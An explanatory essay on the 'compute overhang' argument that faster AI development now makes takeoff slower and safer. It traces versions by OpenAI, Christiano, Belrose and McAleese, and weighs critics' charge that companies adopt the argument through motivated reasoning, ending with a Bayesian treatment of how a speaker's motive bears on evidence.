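# Overhang arguments and the charge that AI companies use them to justify acceleration

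## The overhang argument and the charge of motivated reasoning

In debates about the pace of artificial intelligence, an overhang is a stock of unused means for making AI more capable. The most discussed kind is compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems. If chips pile up while nobody trains stronger systems on them, the next developer to try can make a large jump. People who make the overhang argument conclude that building more capable AI sooner is safer, because developers then use up the stock gradually. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, gave a version of this argument in 2023. Critics reply that AI companies believe it because they profit from believing it.

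The overhang argument links AI timelines to takeoff speed. Timelines are estimates of when AI will reach a stated level, usually human-level AI, which much of the literature calls artificial general intelligence (AGI). Takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. The two are independent by definition, so human-level AI could arrive next year and improve slowly for decades, or arrive in 2060 and far surpass human ability within a month. According to the overhang argument, however, reaching human-level AI sooner would make takeoff slower.

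### Kinds of overhang

Researchers disagree on what "overhang" means. *Taboo "compute overhang"*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, advises writers to define the term each time or give it up. In the sense that matters most for the argument, compute overhang (or hardware overhang) is existing computing power that nobody yet uses for the most capable AI, so capability could jump once somebody does. Zach Stein-Perlman, in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), suggests measuring it as the number of factors of ten by which leading companies could quickly enlarge their training runs if they wanted to and the rules let them.

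OpenAI's 2023 statement, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, linked short timelines to "less of a compute overhang" without defining the phrase, and readers interpreted it in two ways.

"Overhang" may mean hardware that is idle when someone works out how to build human-level AI. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful systems already exists when the software arrives, so the world goes almost at once from one such system to a great many. The number could be large because training takes far more hardware than running. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post guessed that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 chips and could run it on about 8, in which case the training hardware alone could run more than a thousand copies. But short timelines do not obviously shrink an overhang of idle hardware. A commenter on *Taboo "compute overhang"* observed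 that if today's methods already sufficed for human-level AI, it could arrive before companies had attempted the largest training runs they were capable of, leaving a good deal of room to scale up.

The phrase may instead refer to inefficient use of compute. The first human-level system will probably need more compute than better designs would need for the same work, and the overhang is the difference. The same commenter called this "post-AGI" overhang, to distinguish it from idle hardware, and then redefined it as the difference in how much intelligence each design gets from the same training compute. The new definition makes the danger easier to see, since an AI that improved its own design could become much more capable without any new chips. The commenter thought shorter timelines clearly mean less overhang in this sense, and wondered whether Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had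 meant it this way.

The usual case against pausing AI development concerns the stock of hardware that would grow during the pause. Chip sales and budgets give some idea of how much idle hardware is available, but they are not evidence of how inefficient a future AI system would be, which nobody can measure until the system exists.

Improved methods, like chips, can accumulate before anyone uses them for a new model. This unused stock of methods is called an algorithmic overhang. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* reports that software for a standard production-planning problem became 43 million times faster between 1988 and 2003, with better hardware contributing a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms the remaining 43,000. For AI, *The Closing Window* (2026) collects estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

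That range is very wide, and part of the gain may depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 percent of its estimated efficiency gains, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two innovations whose benefit depends on the size of the training run. Much of the value of such methods would appear only when large runs resumed, which is also when the extra chips would be put to use.

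A capability overhang, by contrast, is the gap between what existing AI systems can do and what people get them to do. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) describes it as the gap between AI's abilities and the value that most people, businesses and countries get from them. Broader use closes this gap, but training a stronger model may well widen it.

### The argument in premises

Rose Hadshar and Alex Lintz set out the case at length in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (2023). They wrote as outsiders who wanted to state OpenAI's position fairly and did not fully accept it. Without its side arguments, the reasoning runs:

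1. Usable compute keeps growing whether or not anyone develops more capable AI with it.
2. A delay in development therefore ends in a faster jump.
3. A fast jump is more dangerous than a slow climb.
4. Time spent with capable systems is worth more for safety than time before they exist.
5. So advancing now can reduce risk.

People who model overhang may simply assume that compute keeps growing. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), assumes that compute doubles every six months even while two rival countries observe a joint pause. The worry about overhang follows directly from that assumption. A country six months behind would need 12 months to catch the halted leader at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months two years in, with the gap in capability unchanged.

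Extra compute yields a jump in capability only if developers can use it immediately. Stein-Perlman contrasts two simplified models. In one, developers return to the curve they would have followed as soon as a restriction ends. In the other, progress resumes from where it stopped at the old rate, so a two-year pause leaves capability permanently two years behind. Stein-Perlman places the truth somewhere in between, and doubts that developers would fully catch up because a team does better at a very large training run if it did one a tenth of the size a year earlier. A jump also requires the restriction to end suddenly, since loosening it gradually would make the extra compute available only gradually.

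Hadshar and Lintz argue that speed is dangerous because governments and the public need time to respond to each new ability. They add that developers will probably rely on each generation of AI to help make the next one safe, which works poorly if the next one is far stronger.

Even so, Gan (2026) shows in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that a sudden jump in capability is worse than a gradual rise to the same level only under an additional assumption. Gan separates two risks. The first accumulates each month that a model of a given ability is in the world, while the second comes from moving to a stronger model and depends on how far the frontier moves. If doubling the speed of progress only doubles the monthly risk from moving, the total risk from moving the whole distance stays the same, and faster progress shortens exposure to the first risk along the way.

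In Gan's scenario, which uses illustrative numbers, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent if AI takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to surpassing top human experts. A 12-month pause at the start lowers that chance by 4.7 percentage points, even if nobody learns anything during it, because developers then move through the later, more dangerous capability levels faster. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the chance. An early pause can backfire through speed only if danger rises more than in proportion to speed. Danger may well rise that way, for the reasons Hadshar and Lintz give, but counting chips cannot show that it does.

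The value of late time is just as open to dispute. Hadshar and Lintz expect safety researchers to do most of their useful work on very powerful systems once these exist, and they note that regulation tends to respond to what has already happened. The case depends on how much more a late month is worth than an early one. One commenter on their essay estimated that a pause gains about six months now but loses three months later. On those figures, advancing is better only if a late month is worth more than two early ones. Another commenter put the ratio at ten to one, which strongly favours advancing, whereas a ratio of one and a half to one would favour the pause.

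Some people fear a hardware overhang because of who could then build AI. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that cheap hardware lets more organisations build dangerous AI, including small ones with no money for safety work. That danger has little to do with speed and would remain even if every step in capability were small.

### A two-year halt

Suppose that the compute available for the largest training run doubles every year, and that all training of frontier models (the most capable of their time) stops for two years. The first model after the halt can use four times as much compute as the last model before it. Without the halt, developers would have trained a model in between, with twice the compute of the last model before the halt.

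The model at 4 arrives at the end of the second year with or without the halt. With the halt, people spend another year with nothing stronger than the model at 1, instead of a year with the model at 2. Someone who uses the example to argue against halting has to hold that the year with the model at 2 would have been worth more, because people would have learned from it and been better prepared for the model at 4.

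Other growth rates make the step much larger. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that the compute budgets of notable models have grown about 4.1-fold a year, which gives a factor of about 17 over two years. If methods also kept improving 3-fold a year, the low end of the published range, over two years they would multiply the example's factor of 4 by 9, to 36. A commenter on *Against "argument from overhang risk"* imagined a three-year pause with three new generations of chips, each four times as good as the last. The same money would then buy 64 times the compute.

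Critics first attack the assumption behind all these figures, that growth continues at the same rate during the halt. Jeffrey Heninger illustrates the overhang worry with a five-year ban in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), but notes that AI developers are among the main buyers of the chips in question. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* extends the point to research on algorithms and to supporting infrastructure, arguing that a pause would reduce demand for all of these. If the halt cut the growth of compute from 100 percent a year to 25 percent, the factor of 4 would shrink to about 1.6.

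The example also assumes that the halt ends everywhere on the same day and that developers can use the whole stock immediately. It measures only compute, and a model trained with four times the compute need not be four times as capable by any useful standard.

### Small steps and early steps

Gradualism is the claim that AI progress is continuous, or that people can keep it so, and that many small steps are safer than a few large ones. OpenAI wrote in its statement that "a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one." Gradualism underlies iterative deployment, the practice of releasing each model to the public so that developers and society can learn from it before the next one comes out.

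Gradualism is about the size of the steps in AI development, so it doesn't settle the overhang argument's question of when to take them. Someone can consistently want each model to be only slightly stronger than the last and want five years between models. Hadshar and Lintz grant that a slow takeoff looks safer "in the abstract" after long timelines than after short ones, because long timelines add time before takeoff without reducing the time during it. Their case for starting early depends on a further claim, that waiting makes a slow takeoff harder to achieve. One reason they give is compute overhang. Another is that only a handful of companies led the field in 2023, all of them Western, and these might coordinate more easily than a larger and more varied group would later.

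Small steps can also follow one another very quickly. Scott Alexander's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023) compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which rises gradually from each millimetre to the next but is still very steep. It discusses a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes clearly superhuman within another year. A record of continuous progress is therefore weak evidence that people will have time to adapt.

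### The charge

Motivated reasoning is forming or keeping a belief partly because one wants it to be true, usually without noticing. Unlike a liar, the person sincerely holds the belief, but they have held the arguments for it to a lower standard than the arguments against it.

Critics accuse AI companies of motivated reasoning about the overhang argument. These companies earn revenue, raise money and attract staff by building stronger models soon, and if the overhang argument is right, doing so is also responsible. Critics find the match too convenient. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), Alexander asked readers to imagine ExxonMobil issuing a fine statement on climate change that promised to do everything environmentalists want once the threat starts to be real. Even sympathetic outsiders face the same suspicion. A commenter on Hadshar and Lintz's essay had explained the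 case for short timelines several times to people in the effective altruism movement, and expected audiences to find it very weak and to assume motivated reasoning behind it.

Yet some people who want AI development to slow down also worry about overhang. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks most of the world should seriously consider superintelligence before anyone builds it, but he grants in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* that a moratorium could backfire by letting compute accumulate.

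The charge raises three questions. What evidence would refute the overhang argument, and would the companies that use it accept that evidence? How far do commercial incentives determine which safety arguments a company adopts? Has the overhang argument ever led a company to slow down, as an argument about the safest pace sometimes should?

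## Who has made the argument, and in what form

*Planning for AGI and beyond*, which Sam Altman signed and OpenAI published in February 2023, makes the overhang argument in part of one sentence. Altman sorted possible futures by whether timelines are short or long and whether takeoff is slow or fast. He wrote that "many of us think" the safest of the four combinations is "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds." Short timelines seemed to him easier to coordinate around and more likely to produce a slow takeoff "due to less of a compute overhang." A slow takeoff would give people more time to learn by experiment how to make AI safe, and to adapt to it.

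Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) had already discussed the worry that spare hardware could make takeoff abrupt. Altman cites the same danger as a reason to prefer short timelines.

Altman offered no evidence for the clause about overhang, such as an estimate of how much compute was idle or how quickly the stock was growing, or an example from another technology. The nearest thing to evidence is a remark elsewhere in the document that OpenAI's best safety work "has come from working with our most capable models," but the company didn't name the work. If the remark is true, it supports the view that safety research is more useful once strong systems exist, but it has no bearing on whether waiting makes takeoff faster. OpenAI also expected that even a transition that began slowly would go "pretty quickly in the final stages," which limits how much time a slow takeoff could provide.

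Shorter timelines may not be safer overall, even if short timelines with a slow takeoff are the safest combination. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of catastrophe with a slow takeoff is 5 percent on short timelines and 8 percent on long ones, and that with a fast takeoff it is 40 percent on short timelines and 30 percent on long ones. If long timelines give an even chance of a slow takeoff, their overall risk is 19 percent. Short timelines are then safer only if they raise the chance of a slow takeoff above 60 percent. At 55 percent, their overall risk is about 21 percent. With numbers like these, the answer depends on how much a smaller overhang raises the chance of a slow takeoff, which Altman did not estimate.

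OpenAI had an obvious stake in the answer, since it sold access to its models and had raised billions of dollars from Microsoft. The document acknowledges the incentive problem and cites a cap on shareholders' returns and a controlling nonprofit as protections. It also says OpenAI would change its plans for continuous deployment if the dangers came to outweigh the benefits. Altman ranked these futures in OpenAI's plan for building successively more powerful systems. A reader who accepts his ranking has a safety reason not to wait, although Altman never wrote that developers should therefore build faster.

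### Learning from released systems

In March 2025 OpenAI made a gradualist case without mentioning overhang. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, it wrote that it used to picture AGI as a single moment when AI would go from toy problems to changing the world, but now saw the first AGI as "just one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness."

OpenAI concluded from this change of view that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety." If AGI comes in one leap, it reasoned, developers can only rehearse for the leap and must treat weak systems with more caution than their abilities seem to warrant. If AGI comes continuously, developers make each system safe by learning from the one before. This argument concerns whether to release what the company has built, while the 2023 argument concerned when to build powerful AI.

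OpenAI's evidence was that models have so far become steadily more useful. On the same page, however, the company expected AGI to begin transforming the world within a few years, and eventually to leave it more different from today's world than today's is from that of the 1500s. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, asked what "continuous" was supposed to mean here. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* calls the company's messaging about the pace of development confusing. Altman has since described the same combination of speed and smoothness more cheerfully, writing in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started" and that it was so far "much less weird than it seems like it should be."

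Progress also has to come in small steps if lessons from one model are to carry over to the next. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Fortune that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models very often and changes little between them. He was not convinced that OpenAI's releases would differ so little. OpenAI granted that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It added that some future models might be too risky for general release, and that it might then restrict them to trusted users or release only tools the AI had developed.

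The sharpest public criticism came from Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, and concerned GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019. OpenAI had attributed its handling of the model to the old belief that AGI would arrive in a sudden leap. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* that Brundage, who had taken part in the discussions about GPT-2, praised most of the new document but denied that this belief had played any part in the decision. He called the staged release an early case of iterative deployment.

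Brundage was concerned about what the retelling implied for future warnings. He saw "a burden of proof being set up" that treats people who raise concerns as alarmists and requires them to show overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before the company will act. "Otherwise, just keep shipping," he wrote, calling this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

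Brundage knew firsthand why OpenAI had held GPT-2 back, though he was also defending a decision he had helped make. His charge about the burden of proof is harder to establish. OpenAI set no such standard of evidence in the document, and wrote that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise. But it treated the one past act of caution it discussed at any length as part of a mistaken view of the world. The wording of that passage seems to have changed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quoted a version with "disproportionate" to describe the caution relative to the systems' apparent power, where OpenAI's page now has "outsized."

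### OpenAI's arguments in 2026

OpenAI used the word "overhang" again in January 2026, this time to mean a capability overhang, or people's underuse of existing AI. *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) measures depth of use by counting the text that OpenAI's models generate while reasoning towards an answer. Among subscribers on the same plan, a user at the 95th percentile used seven times as much of this reasoning as the median user. Across more than 70 countries, the leading countries used three times as much per person as the lagging ones. Even among active users of the paid business version, 19 percent had never tried data analysis.

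These figures compare some users with others, not use with what the models could do. If every subscriber doubled their use, the ratio of seven would stay the same. OpenAI called the measure an imperfect proxy. The German technology site heise online objected in *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* that OpenAI cannot see how much people in each country use other companies' models. It added that nobody can derive an effect on productivity from the figures, let alone a causal one.

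OpenAI warned of an economic harm. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who runs the company's programme for governments, wrote in *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026) that a few countries would pull ahead while others fell behind in ways hard to reverse. He did not mention a sudden jump in AI's abilities, and the remedies were education schemes, skills certificates and other partnerships with OpenAI. This is an argument for adopting AI faster, and it does not support the claim that training stronger models now makes later progress smoother. If anything, the company's diagnosis supports slowing innovation. It attributed the gap to innovation outpacing adoption, and slower innovation would also narrow such a gap, but the report recommends only more adoption.

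In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave a different reason for speed. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) called for stronger safeguards and international coordination. He also wrote that the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other AI, and that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness" (quoted in Willison, 2026). This argument would hold even if a pause left no compute overhang, as long as someone else kept building dangerous systems.

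Pachocki also expects less smooth progress than OpenAI described in 2025. The essay, quoted in the OpenAI forum thread *Jakub Pachocki, Chief Scientist at OpenAI*, forecasts that the next few years will probably bring "further capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude," with AI increasingly driving its own development. Pachocki said OpenAI would unilaterally hold off on further scaling if necessary. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further and asked AI developers to agree on limits to how intelligent superintelligence gets. They want safeguards in place before each increase, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

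### Versions from outside the companies

In January 2023, Paul Christiano used an overhang argument to defend his own research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people judge a model's answers, and developers then train the model to give answers that people would judge favourably. Christiano worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 and later led the team that applied it to language models. He left at the start of 2021 to return to theoretical research. Some people concerned about AI safety thought RLHF had done harm by making AI more useful and profitable, and so hastening dangerous systems.

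Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, replied that RLHF mattered little to profits at the time and that others would have developed it anyway. His overhang argument was that without RLHF, people would underestimate for longer what AI could do, so progress would be slower for a while and then more abrupt once they realised their mistake and investment rushed in. He would rather see the first AI able to transform the world come from a training run costing $10 billion than from one costing $1 billion, because the cheaper run would leave more room for spending to rise sharply afterwards. He expected most of the useful safety work to happen when researchers have systems close to the dangerous level, and faster progress at that stage would leave less time for it.

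The overhang in this version consists more of unmade investment and unnoticed ability than of idle chips, so it is closer to a capability overhang than to a compute overhang. This version also supplies the link to sudden change that OpenAI's 2026 report lacks. Christiano concluded only that the effects would "claw back most of the benefits" of slowing progress by avoiding RLHF, so some benefit from slowing down would remain. He thought the research worthwhile mainly because of what it had done for safety.

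Christiano no longer worked at OpenAI, but he still had a reputation at stake and was open about it. In a footnote added long after he published the post, he guessed that he was among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, though not among the top ten, and that his work had brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. In the comments, a reader disputed his claim that RLHF mattered little to profits. The reader guessed that ChatGPT alone had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of investment, and that most of its success was due to RLHF. Christiano answered that ChatGPT made such an impression because people had underestimated language models, and that they would have realized this sooner or later, probably when GPT-4 appeared. This defence again relies on the overhang argument, since it assumes that the reaction would have come later anyway.

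Nora Belrose drew a much stronger conclusion in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (September 2023), arguing that a government moratorium would make catastrophe more likely. She was a researcher at EleutherAI, a nonprofit that develops and publishes open AI models, but took part as an individual in an online debate about pausing AI. She gave three reasons, which Marginal Revolution's *Does an AI Pause make sense?* (2023) reprinted: safety researchers would have only weaker models to test their ideas on, a fast takeoff would become more likely, and research would move underground or to countries with looser rules.

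Belrose raised the overhang as part of her point about fast takeoff. She noted that the leading proposals for a pause would stop the training of stronger models but let chip research continue. If computing power per dollar kept doubling every 2.5 years, it would grow 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. Existing models would improve even during the pause, since they do better when they have enough computing power to generate many ideas and check their work. If the pause ended suddenly, developers could immediately train new models on the improved hardware. Belrose conceded that a gradual ending would help, but she doubted that governments would manage one well.

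She attributed almost all the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI to fast takeoff, so in her view even a modest increase in its likelihood could outweigh the benefits of a pause. But the multiples she cited apply to long pauses. At her rate, hardware improves by only about 15 percent in six months, the pause requested in a widely signed open letter earlier that year. *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post about the debate, nevertheless lists compute overhang among the reasons a six-month pause might leave the world worse off. For the overhang to matter much in six months, companies would also have to buy many more chips or improve their methods considerably.

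Belrose openly placed the burden of proof on those who want a moratorium, because governments do not pause most new technologies. A commenter complained that her target, a temporary halt in some countries, was a straw man, since others in the debate wanted a halt as a stopgap on the way to international regulation. She later added a note to the essay saying that she would also oppose a global pause, because the institutions needed to enforce it could lead to permanent tyranny. She would therefore oppose a pause even if the overhang argument were refuted. She did not recommend that companies speed up.

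Stephen McAleese had favored nearly the opposite policy a year earlier, though he agreed that overhang is dangerous. In an August 2022 paper that names no employer, McAleese estimated, very roughly, that each year of alignment research (work on making AI pursue the goals people intend) lowers the risk from superintelligence by one percentage point. Natural disasters, nuclear war and similar existing dangers add only about 0.003 percentage points of risk a year, so they give little reason to hurry. New technologies such as engineered pathogens might give more reason.

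McAleese considered having large, well-funded AI developers spend heavily on hardware, so that one of them would reach superintelligence before cheap chips let anyone build it. But this might bring superintelligence sooner and leave less time for alignment research, and he judged that the net effect "could easily be negative." He suggested slowing down hardware instead, so that only a few large and visible organisations could build superintelligence when it first became possible, without reducing the time for safety work. He thought this would be difficult because chipmakers have strong incentives to improve their products. He considered it more feasible for cloud companies to refuse large amounts of compute to customers they do not trust.

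### Offsetting a cost and outweighing it

Christiano explained how far he would take the argument when Conjecture, a company working on alignment, attacked his post. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) argues that no clear line separates using up a capability overhang from discovering new capabilities. In Conjecture's view, using up the overhang also advances AI, and nobody can tell in advance which abilities are safe to add to which model. Conjecture gave the example of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model is prompted to write out its reasoning step by step, and claimed that progress had been slower while few people knew about the method. Christiano doubted this and thought the method had spread when models became good enough to benefit from it.

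In the comments, Christiano called it "a really strong bet" that faster progress now tends to mean slower progress later. He treated the size of the effect, and how much more valuable time is near the end than now, as open questions and gave illustrative numbers for both. He wrote that he was "not saying this makes progress net positive." He thought faster progress had probably been good until around GPT-3, in 2020, and was probably bad by 2023, though less bad than people who ignore overhang would think. He added that he might well change his mind if safety work done in 2023 turned out to have achieved very little. Conjecture agreed that faster progress had gone from good to bad, but put the turning point at about GPT-2.

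The weak and strong versions of the argument differ over whether the safety benefit of speeding AI up exceeds the loss. Speeding AI up by a year means losing some preparation, but it helps if later progress is slower as a result. Christiano held that this benefit is real but probably smaller than the loss. Anyone who wants to go faster for the sake of safety has to show that it is larger. Chips that pile up during a pause are evidence that the benefit exists, but they don't show that it exceeds the loss. A critic who shows that the loss is larger refutes the strong version but not Christiano's weak one.

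OpenAI's 2023 sentence supports building sooner only if the strong version of the argument is true, although part of the gain could come from coordination. Belrose had to argue only that a pause does more harm than good, and she counted harms unrelated to overhang. Her conclusion is as firm as any of the others, but it applies to a particular kind of government policy, so it doesn't imply that a company already working at full speed would make the world safer by speeding up.

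People outside OpenAI had published versions of the argument before Altman's statement, so the company didn't invent the worry to suit its business. McAleese's paper came out six months earlier and Christiano's post one month earlier, and neither author needed the argument to sell a product. A critic who dismisses the premise as corporate rationalisation has to explain why McAleese and Christiano accepted it too.

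Their agreement is weaker evidence that the premise is true, because they did not reach it independently. OpenAI thanked Christiano for reviewing a draft of *Planning for AGI and beyond*, and Belrose quoted Altman in support of her view that developers need more than one attempt at getting AI right. People who read one another and write for the same forums can share a mistake. None of them had measured how much a delay steepens later progress. Belrose had a trend in chip prices, and Christiano and McAleese relied on rough personal estimates. Outsiders' belief in the argument also does not explain why OpenAI adopted it. An advocate of faster development can cite Christiano or McAleese only for the premise, since both thought overhang was a real danger but neither concluded that AI should advance faster.

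## What critics infer from the companies' motives, and when the inference is sound

In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Scott Alexander raises several suspicions about OpenAI by comparing it with an oil company. He imagines an environmentalist who is at first pleased with ExxonMobil's climate promises, then wonders why the company thinks the threat is still to come, whether it will keep pumping oil until then, and "Are they maybe just lying?" Even if the company is honest, its profits may bias it towards waiting for a final proof that never arrives.

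Alexander also had a reason for doubt that did not depend on motive. A company that wanted society to adapt gradually would release a new model only after people had adjusted to the last one and researchers had learned what they could from it. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, had helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February 2023 and planned to announce GPT-4 within months. He therefore guessed at fuller arguments the company might have in mind.

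One of these arguments concerned compute. If researchers work hard on AI now, they will find the easy improvements in method, and further progress will require enormous computers, which companies build slowly and visibly. If researchers hold back, an AI slightly smarter than people might find those improvements itself and become far more capable before anyone noticed. The overhang in this version consists of undiscovered methods rather than idle chips. Alexander was sceptical. Safety researchers told him that they already had enough work to do on existing models, and one said that the case for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on. The plan also relied on companies becoming cautious just when their products became most lucrative.

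Alexander considered the cynical reading only after that: OpenAI was an ordinary corporation issuing pleasant statements to defuse criticism. It had never explained well why it joined and sped up a race that people worried about AI had hoped to avoid. Perhaps its leaders were "just the kind of people who would do that sort of thing." Alexander disliked this conclusion and said he was trying to resist it. But FTX, a cryptocurrency company whose founder had also published well-written promises to do good, had recently collapsed, and he wished he had been more suspicious. He advised thanking OpenAI and pressing it for firmer commitments.

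Nate Soares of MIRI commented on a draft of the statement at Altman's invitation. He told Altman that releasing weaker systems would not remove the danger of having only one attempt with a much stronger one. He added that the policy looked like a rationalisation for making AI more capable because the work was enjoyable, more than because it was profitable. Soares also responded to the remark that OpenAI's best safety work came from its most capable models. He said that if capabilities stopped advancing immediately, researchers would still have many years of useful safety work to catch up on.

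Soares later published his comments alongside the final text. He thought Altman had cut some passages and reworded others to allow for more points of view, at times including Soares's own, but had not changed his mind on the main disagreements. That pattern fits an author who was managing appearances, but it fits one who considered the objections and rejected them just as well. Soares partly blamed himself for putting the objections too mildly.

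*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Katja Grace, 2022), published two months before OpenAI's statement, was aimed mostly at people who feared AI. In Grace's experience, people who would happily spend decades on the technical problem of making a superintelligence safe gave up on slowing AI down at the first obstacle. "They want to write it off," she concluded. Few of the motives she listed were commercial. Some people hoped to live long enough to enjoy what advanced AI might bring, and some found it painful to side with Luddites or uncomfortable to obstruct other people's work. Evidently, people can think wishfully in favour of speed without being paid by an AI company. Grace called the arguments that speed helps safety plausible but "also plausibly wrong," and knew of no decisive analysis either way.

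The harshest version comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that Altman used the argument as an "excuse" for going as fast as possible, and that his later drive to build far more computing hardware showed the argument to be hollow. They call the episode a decent case study in how AI executives "latch onto whatever argument they think might fly." This attributes more to Altman than he wrote, since he never said that OpenAI should go as fast as possible. Because Soares contributed to both the supplement and the comments on the draft, they should not count as two independent judgements of the company.

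### Insincerity, motivated reasoning and selection

These critics conflate three accusations that have different consequences. The first is insincerity, where executives repeat an argument they do not believe. The second is motivated reasoning, where they believe the argument because it suits them. The third is selection. Only people who already think it acceptable to build very powerful AI will found a company to do so, and they will tend to hire others who agree, so the company ends up with convenient beliefs even though nobody in it has changed their beliefs for convenience.

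If executives are insincere, we should expect them to tell different audiences different things, contradict the argument in private, and drop it when it works against their interests. Yudkowsky and Soares give an example of the first in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status and raise investment?*. In 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." By their account, he did not mention that threat when he addressed Congress in 2023, and instead listed privacy, children's safety, accuracy, disinformation, cybersecurity and economic effects. Altman may have tailored his message, or his view may have changed in eight years. In either case, the mismatch concerns how dangerous AI is, not the overhang argument. To show that he did not believe in the overhang, critics would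 need something like an internal message dismissing it, and they cite none.

Insincerity is also less clear-cut than it sounds. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, another part of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares observe that what people say in public, what they tell themselves and what they expect to happen can differ. An executive might agree with the overhang argument for years without using it to predict or decide anything. That executive would not be lying, but their conduct would look much like a liar's to an outsider.

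Motivated reasoning should leave other traces. Believers would defend the argument as firmly in private as in public. They would scrutinize objections more than supporting points, and keep the conclusion even when their reasons for it changed. Employees with a lot of equity should also be more convinced than colleagues with little, and people should become less convinced after they leave and sell their shares.

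Grace's observation about unequal standards fits this pattern, but she drew it from her own conversations, mainly with people outside the companies. Yudkowsky and Soares offer more relevant evidence. They report that AI researchers, when asked why they build something so dangerous now, often answer that China would otherwise do it first. The two object that this "isn’t what they said when OpenAI began." Motivated reasoning could explain why the researchers give a new reason for an old conclusion, but so could the appearance of a serious foreign competitor in the meantime. Comparing employees who hold different amounts of equity would be more informative, but none of these critics did so.

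If selection explains the belief, people at the companies should have held it before they had a financial stake and should keep it if they lose that stake. Sceptics should also have been missing from the start. Two of the critics, Yudkowsky and Soares, say they told Altman and Elon Musk, before the two co-founded OpenAI, that the idea seemed foolish and likely to increase danger. They say they also advised Dario Amodei, who now runs the rival company Anthropic, against scaling AI up before he joined OpenAI. Some people in 2015 worried that making superintelligence safe might be as hard as launching rockets, but Yudkowsky and Soares write that "none of them founded OpenAI."

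This is decent evidence that leaders are selected for a willingness to build. It is weaker evidence about the overhang argument, because selection may explain who leads the company without explaining why those leaders make that argument. Altman published his sentence on overhang more than seven years after OpenAI's founding, and the critics do not show that its founders held the view at the start.

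The accusations also call for different remedies. Leaked documents could expose an insincere executive, and taking away equity might eventually correct one whose reasoning is motivated. Neither would do much about selection, because even if the chief executive sold every share and resigned, the successor would probably come from the same group of believers.

### From motive to error

Even if a critic proved one of these accusations, the overhang argument could still be correct, because a company's motives for making it don't affect how fast chips accumulate during a pause. A bad motive affects only how much a listener should treat the company's support for the argument as evidence that it is correct.

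Probability theory gives a rule for this. The odds that a claim is true, after someone asserts it, equal the earlier odds multiplied by a ratio:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the assertion if the claim is true ÷ chance of the assertion if it is false)

Suppose a reader thinks the overhang argument has a 20 percent chance of being right, or odds of 1 to 4. If the company would voice the argument with probability 0.9 whether it is true or false, the ratio of the two probabilities is 1, so the odds stay at 1 to 4 and the reader learns nothing from hearing the argument. If the company would voice it with probability 0.9 when it is true but only 0.3 when it is false, the ratio is 3, and the odds rise to 3 to 4, or about 43 percent.

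A commercial motive raises the second probability from 0.3 towards 0.9, because a company that gains from the argument has less reason to keep quiet when it is false. The ratio therefore falls towards 1. The company's endorsement would count against the argument only if the ratio fell below 1, meaning the company was more likely to use the argument when it was false than when it was true. A commercial motive alone gives no reason to expect that, so a critic who thinks the argument less likely to be true merely because OpenAI endorsed it has overcorrected.

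Yudkowsky and Soares are harsh, but they do not make this mistake. They advise readers to give an argument no extra weight when the head of an AI company uses it, which amounts to a ratio of 1. They reject the argument itself on technical grounds, such as the possibility that intelligence has thresholds beyond which a small advance makes a large difference.

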